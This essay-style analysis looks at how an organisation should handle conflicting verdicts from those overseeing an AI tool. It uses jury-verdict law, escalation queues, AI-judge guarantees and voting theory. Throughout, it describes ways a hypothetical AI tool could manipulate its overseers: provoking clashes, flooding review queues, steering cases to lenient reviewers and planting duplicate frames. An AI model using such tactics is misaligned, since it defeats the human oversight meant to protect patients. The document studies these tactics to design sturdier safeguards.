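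Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge ask jurors for a general verdict on who wins and written answers to specific questions. If the answers agree with each other but not with the general verdict, the judge may follow the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict each other, the judge can't enter a judgment and must either send the jury back or order a new trial.

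A party that expects to lose has more to gain from a new trial than from further deliberation, because different jurors give it a fresh chance of winning, as in the rehearing example. Further deliberation returns the question to the same jurors, who heard the evidence and can correct a slip. A party that notices an inconsistency might therefore say nothing until the jurors have gone home, then raise the inconsistency only if it dislikes the result.

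Many courts discourage this by holding that a party who doesn't object in time loses the right to object, which lawyers call waiver. The Fifth Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Team Contractors, L.L.C. v. Waypoint NOLA, L.L.C.* (2020), a dispute over the construction of a New Orleans hotel. In March 2018, a jury found that the hotel's owner had not breached its contract with the builder, yet assigned 10% of the responsibility for the builder's losses to the owner and its project manager. The judge asked the lawyers whether they agreed that there was nothing to ask the jury, and nobody raised the conflict. Almost a month after the jurors had left, the builder asked the judge to change the judgment. She ordered a new trial instead, and in April 2019 a second jury awarded the builder $59,746.43. In September 2020, the appeals court took the award away and reinstated the first verdict, because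 the builder had objected too late.

Waiver works only where the court has an answer to fall back on. The Fifth Circuit explained that if a jury has only found facts and has not said who wins, there is "no fallback general verdict" on which to enter judgment. In that case, even a late objection leads to a new trial.

The Seventh Circuit adopted the same rule that month in *Continental Vineyard LLC v. Randy Dzierzawski* (2020), a dispute between wine businesses, reasoning that a judge can't send a jury back to deliberate once it has disbanded. The court allowed exceptions when a party had no real opportunity to object or when nobody can reconcile the verdict. It also attributed some of the confusion to compound questions, which made it hard to tell what the jury had rejected when it answered "no". A presenter that drafts an overseer's questions could cause similar confusion, though nothing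 in the case suggests that anybody did so on purpose.

Before applying any remedy, federal courts look for a reading that makes the answers consistent. Two of the three judges in the hotel case found one, since the owner could have caused extra costs without breaking its contract. An organisation that checked for such a reading first would have fewer false alarms and fewer rehearings. The check would also give power to whoever does the reconciling, which is a reason not to give that job to the presenter.

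Criminal law handles inconsistent verdicts differently. In *United States v. Powell* (1984), a jury acquitted Betty Lou Powell of conspiring to possess cocaine and of possessing it, but convicted her of using the telephone to facilitate those crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the verdicts could not be rationally reconciled and let them all stand. The jury had made an error, but the Court could not tell which side it had harmed. The jurors might have believed her guilty throughout and acquitted her on some counts out of leniency. The government can't appeal an acquittal, so a new trial on the convictions alone would have let her keep the acquittals and given her another chance to avoid conviction on the rest. Judges would also have had to guess at the jurors' reasons. Courts separately protect defendants by reviewing whether the evidence could support each conviction.

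An overseer's conflicting verdicts can't both stand in this way, because the hospital can't run two settings at once. But inconsistency still need not entitle anyone to another hearing, and a separate review of the evidence can still catch bad approvals whether or not the verdicts agree.

| Court rule | Conduct it discourages | Conduct it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Further deliberation by the same jury | Hoping for a clash in order to get new jurors | Hoping that the jurors will revise the part one dislikes |
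| New trial | Relying on a verdict that makes no sense | Welcoming a clash when one expects to lose |
| Waiver after the jury leaves | Saving an objection until the result is known | Staying silent because one prefers the verdict as it is |
| Inconsistent criminal verdicts stand | Using a clash to reopen convictions while keeping acquittals | Compromise or leniency by jurors |

Strategic silence seems to occur. In the New York Appellate Division's *People v Maldonado*, defence lawyers argued that a verdict was contradictory but let the judge discharge the jury without asking it to reconsider. The court called this "arguably a strategic decision", because further deliberation might have led the jury to convict a co-defendant of a more serious crime.

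For oversight, these rules suggest comparing the answers while the radiologist is still available, and letting her reconsider before anyone arranges a new hearing. If the presenter could have pointed out an inconsistency at that stage, it shouldn't be able to use it later to reopen a refusal. The hospital should still be able to reopen an approval on safety grounds, even if the presenter said nothing, because patients could otherwise be left at risk.

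### Deadlines and the cost of delay

A presenter may want delay for its own sake. In the rehearing example, an undisturbed case needs one rehearing on average, and a case in which the presenter spoils refusals needs 2.3. If hearings are a month apart, spoiling delays the decision by about 40 days. A drug company facing a recall would keep selling its product in the meantime, and would profit even if it eventually lost.

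During those weeks, the hospital's patients bear the risk of missed bleeds and its staff deal with the false alarms, while the tool loses nothing. The tool's incentive to cause delay depends on which setting runs in the meantime. If the hospital runs the new setting as a trial until the radiologist decides, a tool that favours that setting gains from every postponement. Keeping the present setting removes this gain. Switching the tool off would make delay unattractive to it but would bring back Romer and Rosenthal's threat, because the radiologist might approve a poor proposal just to end the wait.

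A deadline limits these gains if the presenter can't move it. The hospital could set it for the day the study reports or the last day it can still choose between the two settings, whichever comes first. If the study will report only after that last day, the hospital has no reason to wait. A clash at the final hearing shouldn't extend the deadline, since that would give the presenter a reason to cause a clash. A deadline by itself also won't make a strongly biased presenter more informative. In Orlov and colleagues' two-period example, the overseer's last chance to act comes at the end of the second period, and the presenter still reveals only as much as it needs to keep her from acting.

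When time runs out, a particular outcome has to take effect, and a named person has to make sure it does. Automatic approval is the riskiest choice when the presenter wants the change, because the presenter can then get it just by keeping the question open until the deadline. Automatic refusal removes that incentive but, like inaction, rewards anyone who prefers things as they are. The hospital has to pick an outcome that people can accept. Otherwise they will extend the deadline when it arrives, and a presenter that has learned to expect extensions has no reason to stop stalling.

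## Is escalation a safe fallback when reviewers are scarce?

Escalation can settle conflicting verdicts if the next reviewer has more skill, more time or information that didn't come from the presenter, and if reviewers can keep up with the cases that arrive. Otherwise it may repeat the first reviewer's problem, delay all the other cases or end in careless approval. A presenter can exploit escalation by influencing the next reviewer's answer or by using up that reviewer's time.

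### What the next reviewer can add

Suppose the hospital passes the radiologist's conflicting answers to its clinical safety officer. The radiologist saw only summary figures, but the officer can open the scans on which the two settings disagree and check whether the extra missed bleeds were dangerous. The findings may give him a reason to prefer one setting however the question is worded.

If the senior reviewer reads only the tool's description, escalation may only pick a frame. If the wording sways him as it swayed the radiologist, he will approve when the covering note quotes only the "found" text, and the records will show a clear verdict from a senior reviewer in place of her conflicting ones. If the note quotes both texts, he may be as torn as she was.

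No study appears to have measured whether the same frames sway a second reviewer. The nearest evidence concerns people who rely on an AI system's account of its own work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a review of research on human oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report that experienced software developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, and people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming a view. This suggests the officer should look at the scans before reading the tool's description and the radiologist's answers.

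The officer's independence also determines what the tool can gain. Let w be the probability that he approves an escalated proposal. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for approval and 0 for refusal, each clash that replaces a refusal is worth an average of 10w to the tool. If w is 20%, a tool that turns refusals into clashes in 40% of cases gains an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per case, before costs.

Escalation then works like an appeal that only the tool can make. An officer who examines the scans and confirms the refusals removes most of the tool's gain, but one who approves whatever he has no time to read increases it.

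### Rules for escalating with a guarantee

Research on AI judges has produced the most precise rules for deciding when to escalate. In *selective evaluation*, a judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case on. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts carry a statistical guarantee:

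1. The judge gives each case a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Developers collect a calibration set of cases on which people have already given verdicts. The main tests used 500.
3. For a candidate threshold t, the developers count how often the judge disagreed with people in cases that scored at least t. From that count they calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
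4. They begin with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it for as long as the upper limit stays within the rate of disagreement they can tolerate, α.

The result is

P(the judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The researchers set δ at 0.1, so about one calibration set in ten may give a threshold that misses the target.

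They then ordered several judges from cheapest to most expensive and escalated a case to the next judge whenever the current one wasn't confident enough. One test used votes from Chatbot Arena and a target of 85% agreement with people. A sequence of three models gave verdicts on 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs, whereas GPT-4 judging every case agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

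The other 36.8% of cases got no verdict from any model, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They are also likely to be harder for people. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each case, an average of 90.2% of people agreed with the majority on cases the models judged, compared with 81.5% on cases left without a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a similar guarantee and marks uncertain cases for human review, but its experiments exclude those cases instead of having people review them. An organisation that relies on such a method still has to find out how good its human reviewers are on the cases they receive.

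The method in Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's *SCOPE* (2026) is close to a multiple-framing check with two frames. An AI judge compares two answers in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities the judge gives to the same answer. If both are 90%, the average is 90% and the measured uncertainty is 0.33, out of a maximum of about 0.69. If they are 90% and 20%, the average is 55% and the uncertainty is 0.69, so the judge will probably abstain. With a target error rate of 10%, the accepted verdicts were wrong 9.7–9.9% of the time.

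### When the presenter adapts to the rule

These guarantees require the calibration cases to resemble the cases that come later. Jung and colleagues assume all the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Badshah and colleagues assume they are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. A presenter that learns which cases the judge accepts and changes its submissions accordingly breaks both assumptions.

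Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the judge's confident verdicts are on ordinary proposals, where it is wrong 5% of the time. The other 5% are on an unusual kind of proposal, where it is wrong 60% of the time. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%, which is within a 10% target. If the presenter finds that the unusual kind does well and submits more of it, until it makes up 30% of the confident verdicts, the error rate rises to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%, even though the judge and the threshold haven't changed.

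Jung and colleagues did test one change of distribution. They calibrated on answers from one group of AI models and tested on answers from another, and still met the target more than 90% of the time, though the judge gave slightly fewer verdicts. That is encouraging for a hospital that buys a new tool, but the models in the second group had not adapted to the judge. However, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that on 500 further examples, agreement with people did not always rise with the judge's confidence, although the procedure relies on that pattern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many AI judges come close to random guessing on material designed to defeat safety measures.

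A presenter that wants cases escalated has an easier task, because the guarantee doesn't limit how many cases the judge escalates. When no threshold meets the target, Badshah and colleagues' method abstains on every case. Human reviewers then receive all the cases, and there are no accepted verdicts to contain errors. A presenter that makes the judge unsure can therefore fill the escalation queue without causing any errors that the guarantee counts.

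### Which reviewer gets the case

When there are several reviewers, a model can be trained to decide who receives each case, an approach machine-learning researchers call learning to defer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to a case can mislead such a model. It distinguishes attacks that aim to send the case to any unsuitable reviewer from attacks that aim to send it to a particular one.

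In one experiment, the system sorted images into 100 categories and could send each image to one of three simulated experts. The third was weak because it knew only a few categories.

| Condition | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Image sent to any unsuitable reviewer | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Image sent to the chosen weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

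The defence lowered performance by 5.8 percentage points when nobody interfered. On two other tasks, predicting house prices and locating objects in pictures, it lowered performance little or not at all.

Its guarantee is narrower than these figures may suggest. Montreuil and colleagues consider every change to the input up to a fixed size and train the model against the worst of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, bringing the training objective close to its best possible value does the same for the worst-case loss from allocating cases. That does not ensure a good reviewer for each case, and the defended system still dropped about 17 points in the "any unsuitable reviewer" condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewording a description, which isn't a small numerical change. Finally, the proof treats the reviewers' answers as fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where the altered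 description sways the reviewer.

For fallback rules, the two aims differ in what the presenter gains. If cases go to unsuitable reviewers at random, the verdicts get worse but don't necessarily favour the presenter. If the presenter can choose the reviewer, it can look for the most lenient one. Suppose one safety officer approves 20% of escalated proposals and another approves 60%. A rota that divides the cases equally gives an approval rate, w, of 40%, while a tool that can steer its cases to the second officer gets 60%. Montreuil and colleagues also describe a financial motive, in which an affiliated specialist earns a fee for every case. With a fixed rota among qualified reviewers, there is no model to mislead, but the hospital loses the benefit of matching cases to expertise.

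### How a small rise in clashes fills a queue

A reviewer who is skilled, independent and correctly chosen can still have too many cases. Suppose that a group of hospitals puts 60 questions a day through a multiple-framing check and sends every clash to one officer, who clears 10 cases a day on average. The standard single-queue model assumes that:

- cases arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate;
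- the time needed for each review varies randomly (following an exponential distribution), and the officer's average speed stays the same however long the queue gets;
- one officer takes the cases in order of arrival, no case drops out and the queue has no maximum length.

If fewer than 10 cases arrive per day, the long-run average time in days from arrival to decision is

1 / (cases cleared per day − cases arriving per day).

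| Share of questions that clash | Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | a quarter of a day | 1.5 |
| 15% | 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 16.5% | 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 16.7% or more | 10 or more | no stable average | grows without limit |

An increase from 15% to 16.5% adds less than one case a day but makes the average wait ten times as long. (Starting from an empty queue, the average could take years to reach ten days, so the officer would first see a slowly growing backlog.) Every case in the queue waits longer, including those from other presenters. A presenter that wants delay needs to cause many clashes when the queue is short, but only a few when the officer is already busy.

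Noise could overload this officer even without manipulation. At the 18% clash rate from the earlier two-frame example, he would receive 10.8 cases a day, and the backlog would grow by about 290 cases a year. If the overseer picked the same outcome 95% of the time in each frame instead of 90%, the clash rate would fall to 9.5%, and the officer would decide most cases the same day. The group should therefore measure its ordinary clash rate before it promises to escalate every clash. It should also leave some spare capacity.

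Hiring more reviewers helps only for a time if the number of cases keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, multiplies the number of submissions by the time each needs and compares this workload with the time reviewers have. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and applies where anybody can submit as much as they like. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, because the number of patients limits the work. But a tool that can propose changes to its own settings at any time has no such limit.

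### When more escalation makes oversight worse

In the queue model, the officer works with the same care however many cases are waiting. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In his simulation, a software guard scores 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software, and escalates those that score above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review after that lowers the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

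| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the lowest level of reliability at the 65th case. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer examines about half of them at that level. If the guard escalates 64%, the reviewer examines 80 actions. Some dangerous actions then go through unchecked, but the reviewer examines far fewer while exhausted.

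Turan chose the simulation's fatigue curve rather than measuring how fast people tire, and he says the harm from escalating too much follows directly from that curve. All the results come from the same 125 actions, which he deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and he labelled which ones were dangerous. When three AI-simulated reviewers labelled the same actions, their majority view matched his labels only 74% of the time. A hospital therefore can't use the percentages to decide how much to escalate, but they show that escalating everything is not automatically the cautious choice. Turan also finds, in the same simulation, that deliberately overloading reviewers can exploit their fatigue, and that escalating fewer routine actions delays the effect.

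### Saturation in practice

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists ways that systems of several AI agents can fail. One is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. This has already happened, without an attack, to a system that asks people for help.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog, and the slow replies sometimes added to congestion. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over.

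More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to an account of a March 2026 public hearing by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't compare its normal load with its capacity.

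One event made many cars uncertain at once, whereas the queue model assumes that requests arrive independently. Staffing that was adequate on an average day would therefore not have been enough. An escalation rule for overseers could fail in the same way if a software update made a thousand descriptions confusing on the same morning. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests, in its words, "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

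Evidence from software development shows a slower kind of saturation. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. These were ordinary reviews rather than escalations, but they put the same pressure on people's time:

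- The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.
- The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.
- Automated review, which had covered about 19% of changes, rose to about 84%.

Changes the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author.

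The researchers found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many defects, and the study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers experience such reviews, also describes fatigue and shallow or skipped checks. It mentions StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of the code.

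### Delay and careless approval

An overloaded reviewer can either fall behind or check each case less thoroughly. If the officer works eight hours and handles 10 cases a day, each gets 48 minutes. If 20 arrive, he can leave half waiting or give each one 24 minutes. At He and colleagues' company, reviews became both slower and less thorough.

The two failures benefit different presenters. A drug company that wants to postpone a recall gains from delay. A tool that seeks approval gains if the officer starts approving proposals he hasn't examined, because that raises w. Suppose w is 20% when he is fresh and 60% when he is overloaded. A clash that replaces a refusal is then worth 6 to the tool instead of 2, so overload gives the tool more reason to cause clashes, which can add to the overload. There is some evidence that hurried reviewers become more lenient. Naito cites a study which found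 that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and that these patents were less often valid.

Careless approval is harder to see in the records than delay because it looks like efficiency. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure counted completed changes, so it reflected the gain in speed but not the decline in human review. The hospital could record how long the officer spends on each case and how often he gives reasons, and occasionally include an old case with a known right answer. If he spent less time on cases and approved more of them, that would be a warning, although it could also mean that the proposals had improved.

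If the present setting is acceptable, the hospital should normally prefer delay. It should give the officer a minimum time for each case and not judge him by the length of his queue. This advice fails when waiting itself causes harm, as in the blackout, where a car waiting for an answer was blocking the road.

### When the queue needs its own fallback

If 12 cases arrive each day and the officer properly reviews 10, at least one in six will never get a proper review, however the hospital orders the queue. The hospital then needs a second fallback rule for those cases. Passing them to an even more senior reviewer only moves the shortage, since that reviewer is probably scarcer. Sending them to AI judges adds capacity but again raises the question of who can influence the judge. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) finds that AI judges that give the same verdict when asked repeatedly often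 abandon it when challenged, and that combining several judges doesn't solve this.

The last rule in the chain must work without a reviewer, and it determines whether an AI can benefit from overloading reviewers. Suppose 20 cases arrive each day, the officer reviews 10 carefully and approves 20% of those, and the other 10 expire.

- If expired cases count as approved, a proposal's overall chance of approval is ½ × 20% + ½ × 100% = 60%. Without the overload it would have been 20%, so a tool that wants approval gains by flooding the queue.
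- If expired cases count as refused, the chance is ½ × 20% = 10%, and the overload hurts the tool. Anyone who prefers the present setting gains, as with inaction.

The hospital can also choose which cases expire, by reviewing those with the most serious consequences first and letting the minor ones lapse. It should judge how serious each case is itself, because a presenter that rates its own proposals could rate them all as urgent.

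The hospital can also stop accepting new proposals once the queue reaches a set length, much as Waymo stopped carrying passengers. This gives the officer time to catch up, and a tool trying to get changes approved would block its own later proposals by filling the queue. But if all presenters share the queue, one trying to prevent changes could fill it to keep everyone else's proposals out, so the hospital would also have to limit how much of the queue each presenter can use.

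## Does requiring a supermajority across frames or judges help?

Requiring a supermajority instead of unanimity stops one stray answer from overturning an otherwise clear verdict. A fallback rule is still needed because some cases will fall short of the threshold. A presenter that prefers the fallback has to change more answers than under a unanimity rule, but changing one may be enough if several frames are near-copies of each other.

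### Counting frames and counting people

The hospital could ask one radiologist the same question in nine frames, which tests whether her opinion stays the same when the question is reworded. But nine matching answers may still rest on one mistake, such as a misread trial result. The hospital could instead ask nine radiologists the question in one frame, which guards against one person's mistake but not against a wording that sways them all.

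Pooling answers across frames and judges can hide why they conflict. Suppose three radiologists each answer in three frames, and six of the nine answers favour the new setting. Two radiologists may have approved in every frame while the third refused in every frame, which means the radiologists disagree with each other. Or all three may have approved in two frames and refused in the third, which means the wording is swaying all of them. A six-of-nine rule approves the setting in both cases. To tell them apart, the hospital should compare each radiologist's answers across the frames before counting how many radiologists approve.

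### Unanimity across frames

For a single overseer, the strictest rule is one like Salant and Rubinstein's, which ranks one option above another only if no frame reverses that order. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops a similar criterion for judging the welfare of people whose choices depend on things like the order of a list. It ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

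They prove that a series of changes, each an improvement by this ranking, can't lead back to where it began. They also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs of options will sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

Requiring agreement across every frame leaves many pairs unranked, because a single reversal is enough to block a ranking. In one example, a shopper picks strawberry jam over any one other flavour and over taking nothing, but takes nothing when thirty flavours are on offer. The criterion then ranks neither strawberry jam nor taking nothing above the other. Adding frames can only remove rankings, and noise alone will remove some of them.

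Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, which can restore some rankings, but want them to state and justify their criteria. In oversight, whoever excludes a "confusing" frame also excludes the answer given in it, so the hospital should decide which frames count before it sees any answers, and the presenter should have no say.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

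A six-of-nine rule reaches a verdict more often by disregarding up to three of the overseer's answers. If k of n frames must agree, n − k + 1 dissenting frames are enough to block a verdict, because they leave at most k − 1 on the other side.

Suppose that the radiologist refuses the new setting with probability p in each of nine frames, independently. The chance of at least k refusals is the sum, for j from k to 9, of

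C(9, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of nine.

| Frames that must agree | Dissents enough to block | Refusal reached if p = 70% | Refusal reached if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 73% |
| 6 | 4 | 73% | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 46% | 23% |
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 7% |
| 9 | 1 | 4% | 1% |

With a threshold of six, a tool that lowers the chance of refusal in each frame from 70% to 60% cuts the share of cases that end in refusal from 73% to 48%. If approval also needs six frames, cases without a verdict rise from about 25% to 42%, and approvals rise from 3% to 10%. A fairly weak influence on each answer can have a large effect on the verdict when the threshold is close to the number of frames that usually support that verdict.

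Unanimity looks much less sensitive to the same influence, which lowers the chance of refusal by only three percentage points, because the radiologist almost never reaches a unanimous verdict anyway. With the earlier invented payoffs of 10 for approval, 4 for the trial that follows a clash and 0 for refusal, exerting this influence raises the tool's average payoff from 1.2 to 2.7 under the six-of-nine rule, but only from 3.84 to 3.96 under unanimity. The tool therefore has little incentive to interfere under unanimity, but that doesn't mean unanimity restrains it, since it already gets more without interfering than it could by interfering under the six-of-nine rule.

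A lower threshold also gives up the guarantee against going round in circles. Suppose that the radiologist ranks three settings differently in different frames:

| Frames | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | B | C |
| 4–6 | B | C | A |
| 7–9 | C | A | B |

Six of the nine frames favour A over B, six favour B over C, and six favour C over A. A tool that proposes one change at a time could get approval to move from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. It could also stop at whichever setting it prefers. This is Condorcet's paradox, with frames in place of voters.

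Requiring seven of the nine frames to agree would prevent a circle among the three settings here. Any frame with a consistent ranking must oppose at least one step of a circle, so nine such frames produce at least nine objections. A six-of-nine rule allows three objections at each of the three steps, or nine in total, so a circle is possible. A seven-of-nine rule allows only two per step, or six in total. With five settings, though, it allows two objections at each of five steps, or ten in total, so a circle is possible again.

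### Near-duplicate frames

The percentages in the threshold table assume that the answers are independent, but real frames often overlap. "Misses 5 in 100" and "fails to find 5 in 100" are almost the same wording, so the radiologist will probably answer both the same way.

Suppose the nine frames are three groups of three near-copies, and she gives the same answer to every frame in a group. If p is still 70%, the chance of a unanimous refusal rises from 4% to 34%. The hospital has effectively tested only three wordings, so nine matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem that the wording made no difference.

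Duplicates can also give one wording a veto. Suppose four of the nine frames are near-copies and the other five are independent. With a threshold of six, those four can block any verdict by themselves. The chance of a refusal falls only slightly, from 73% to 68%, so the hospital might notice nothing unusual in its records. But a tool could now prevent a refusal by finding something that changes her response to one wording, instead of having to change four separate answers. If six frames were near-copies, that one wording would decide every case.

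A presenter that can add frames therefore has a reason to add copies of the ones that get the answer it wants from the overseer. The hospital can prevent this by setting the list of frames itself and counting each group of similar frames once. It could look for such groups in its records, but only among cases where the radiologist's answers were divided, because when she is sure she tends to give the same answer under every frame. Somebody still has to decide which frames count as separate questions.

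### Bonn or Berlin

With several judges, the choice of questions can determine the result even if nobody's views change. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) illustrates this with a simplified version of the German parliament's 1991 debate over whether the parliament and the government should move from Bonn to Berlin. In a committee of three, one member would move both institutions, another only the parliament, and the third only the government.

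The committee can vote on any of three pairs of questions. The answers to any one pair determine where both institutions go, and Cariani and colleagues regard all three pairs as equally good.

| Questions | Majority answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the parliament? Move the government? | Yes, yes | Both move |
| Move the parliament? Have both in the same city? | Yes, no | Only the parliament moves |
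| Move the government? Have both in the same city? | Yes, no | Only the government moves |

Each result is exactly what one of the members wanted, so whoever picks the questions can pick the winner. The clash comes from how the committee combines its members' answers, not from any member being inconsistent or confused.

A supermajority rule doesn't solve this. Every majority in the table is already two-thirds. If the committee requires all three votes, every question goes unanswered under every pair, and a fallback rule has to determine where the institutions go.

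### Rules that ignore the frame

Cariani and colleagues then ask which voting rules give the same result whichever equivalent questions the voters answer. They call such a rule *translation-invariant*. Write vᵢ for voter i's complete set of answers, τ for a translation into another set of questions, and A for the voting rule. The condition is

A(τ(v₁), …, τ(vₙ)) = τ(A(v₁, …, vₙ)).

In words, translating everyone's answers and then voting gives the same result as voting and then translating the outcome.

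Their theorem covers rules that must always return a complete set of answers. It requires at least log₂(n + 2) basic yes-or-no questions for n voters, so four questions are enough for a committee of up to 14. Above that bound, the translation-invariant rules are exactly those that work as follows:

1. Sort the voters into groups whose members agree on everything.
2. Choose one of the groups, looking only at who agrees with whom.
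3. Adopt that group's answers.

Adopting the most common complete view is a sensible rule of this kind, but it needs a way to break ties. If every voter has a different view, the pattern of agreement gives no reason to prefer one voter to another, so the rule has to pick somebody by name or seniority and can't treat voters equally. Cariani and colleagues also prove that every translation-invariant rule above the bound is either a dictatorship, in which one person's view always wins, or *manipulable*. A rule is manipulable if a voter can sometimes bring the group's answer to some question into line with her real opinion by misreporting her views.

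The Bonn committee falls just below the bound, since three voters would need three questions. A rule that ignores the frame and treats all three members equally does exist for that case. It adopts any view that at least two members share and, if all three differ, the one view that nobody holds. Here, that would leave both institutions in Bonn, the only outcome that no member wants. (This rule adapts an example that Cariani and colleagues use to show that their bound is exact.)

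Equal treatment becomes possible again if the rule may leave questions open. One such rule returns the most popular complete view, or every view tied for most popular. On the Bonn committee, it returns all three views and so decides nothing. The result about manipulation also no longer holds. Under a rule that settles a question only when everybody gives the same answer, nobody can get her own answer adopted by misreporting her views, although anybody can keep the question open.

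An oversight panel that wants to treat its members equally, and to reach verdicts that don't depend on which questions are asked, must therefore generally leave some cases without a complete verdict. Those cases still need a fallback rule. Cariani and colleagues acknowledge that some groups cannot leave a question open, and suggest that the solution may lie outside the theory of combining judgements.

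The theorem assumes that voters have fixed views, so it doesn't explain why one radiologist changes her answer with the wording. It also concerns manipulation by voters rather than presenters, although Cariani and colleagues separately warn that a rule which depends on the questions gives people a reason to choose them strategically. The theorem doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question. If an odd number of radiologists vote between the new setting and the present one, a simple majority treats the two settings equally and gives the same result whether the hospital asks about adopting the new one or keeping the present one. The difficulty arises when a presenter can break a proposal into parts and choose which parts the radiologists vote on.

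### Choosing how to count after seeing the votes

Framing can also influence how a panel combines its answers if it hasn't chosen a rule beforehand. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed 260 people the opinions of seven evaluators about an employee. Four evaluators thought him competent and four thought him motivated, but only two thought him both. If the evaluators vote on each quality separately, the majority concludes that he is competent and motivated, but if they vote on whether he is both, the majority concludes that he isn't.

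Sixty-one percent of participants chose the result of the separate votes. Later, they saw the same pattern of votes with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of "competent" and "motivated", and 45% did so. Each time, a majority chose the result that was kinder to the employee, even though this meant counting the votes differently. A second experiment with 244 people replaced "and" with "or", and 57% chose the result of the combined vote in the positive version and 44% in the negative one.

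The two versions describe different employees, so they are not equivalent frames. Someone who worries more about wrongly condemning a person than about wrongly praising one might have good reason to switch methods, and Bonnefon offers a similar explanation. He also always showed the positive version first. Still, he warns that whoever controls the framing may be able to get people to adopt the counting method that suits them. A hospital can avoid this risk by writing down the method and the threshold before anyone votes.

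### Strategic voting on juries

Counting judges' votes raises a separate problem, because each judge may consider what the others' votes imply. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) used this idea in *Convicting the Innocent* to argue against unanimous juries. In their model, a jury convicts only if every juror votes to convict, so a juror's vote affects the verdict only when all the others vote to convict.

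Suppose that each of 12 jurors forms an impression that is right 70% of the time, that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and that the other 11 jurors vote according to their impressions. A juror who thinks the defendant innocent considers the only situation in which her vote matters. In that situation, 11 people had an impression of guilt and one, herself, had an impression of innocence. The odds of guilt are

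(0.7 / 0.3)¹¹ × (0.3 / 0.7) = (7/3)¹⁰,

or about 4,800 to 1. She does better to ignore her own impression and vote to convict. But if the others reason in the same way, their votes no longer show what they thought of the evidence, and a unanimous conviction means much less than it seems to. Feddersen and Pesendorfer conclude that a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people, and also acquit more guilty ones, than many other rules.

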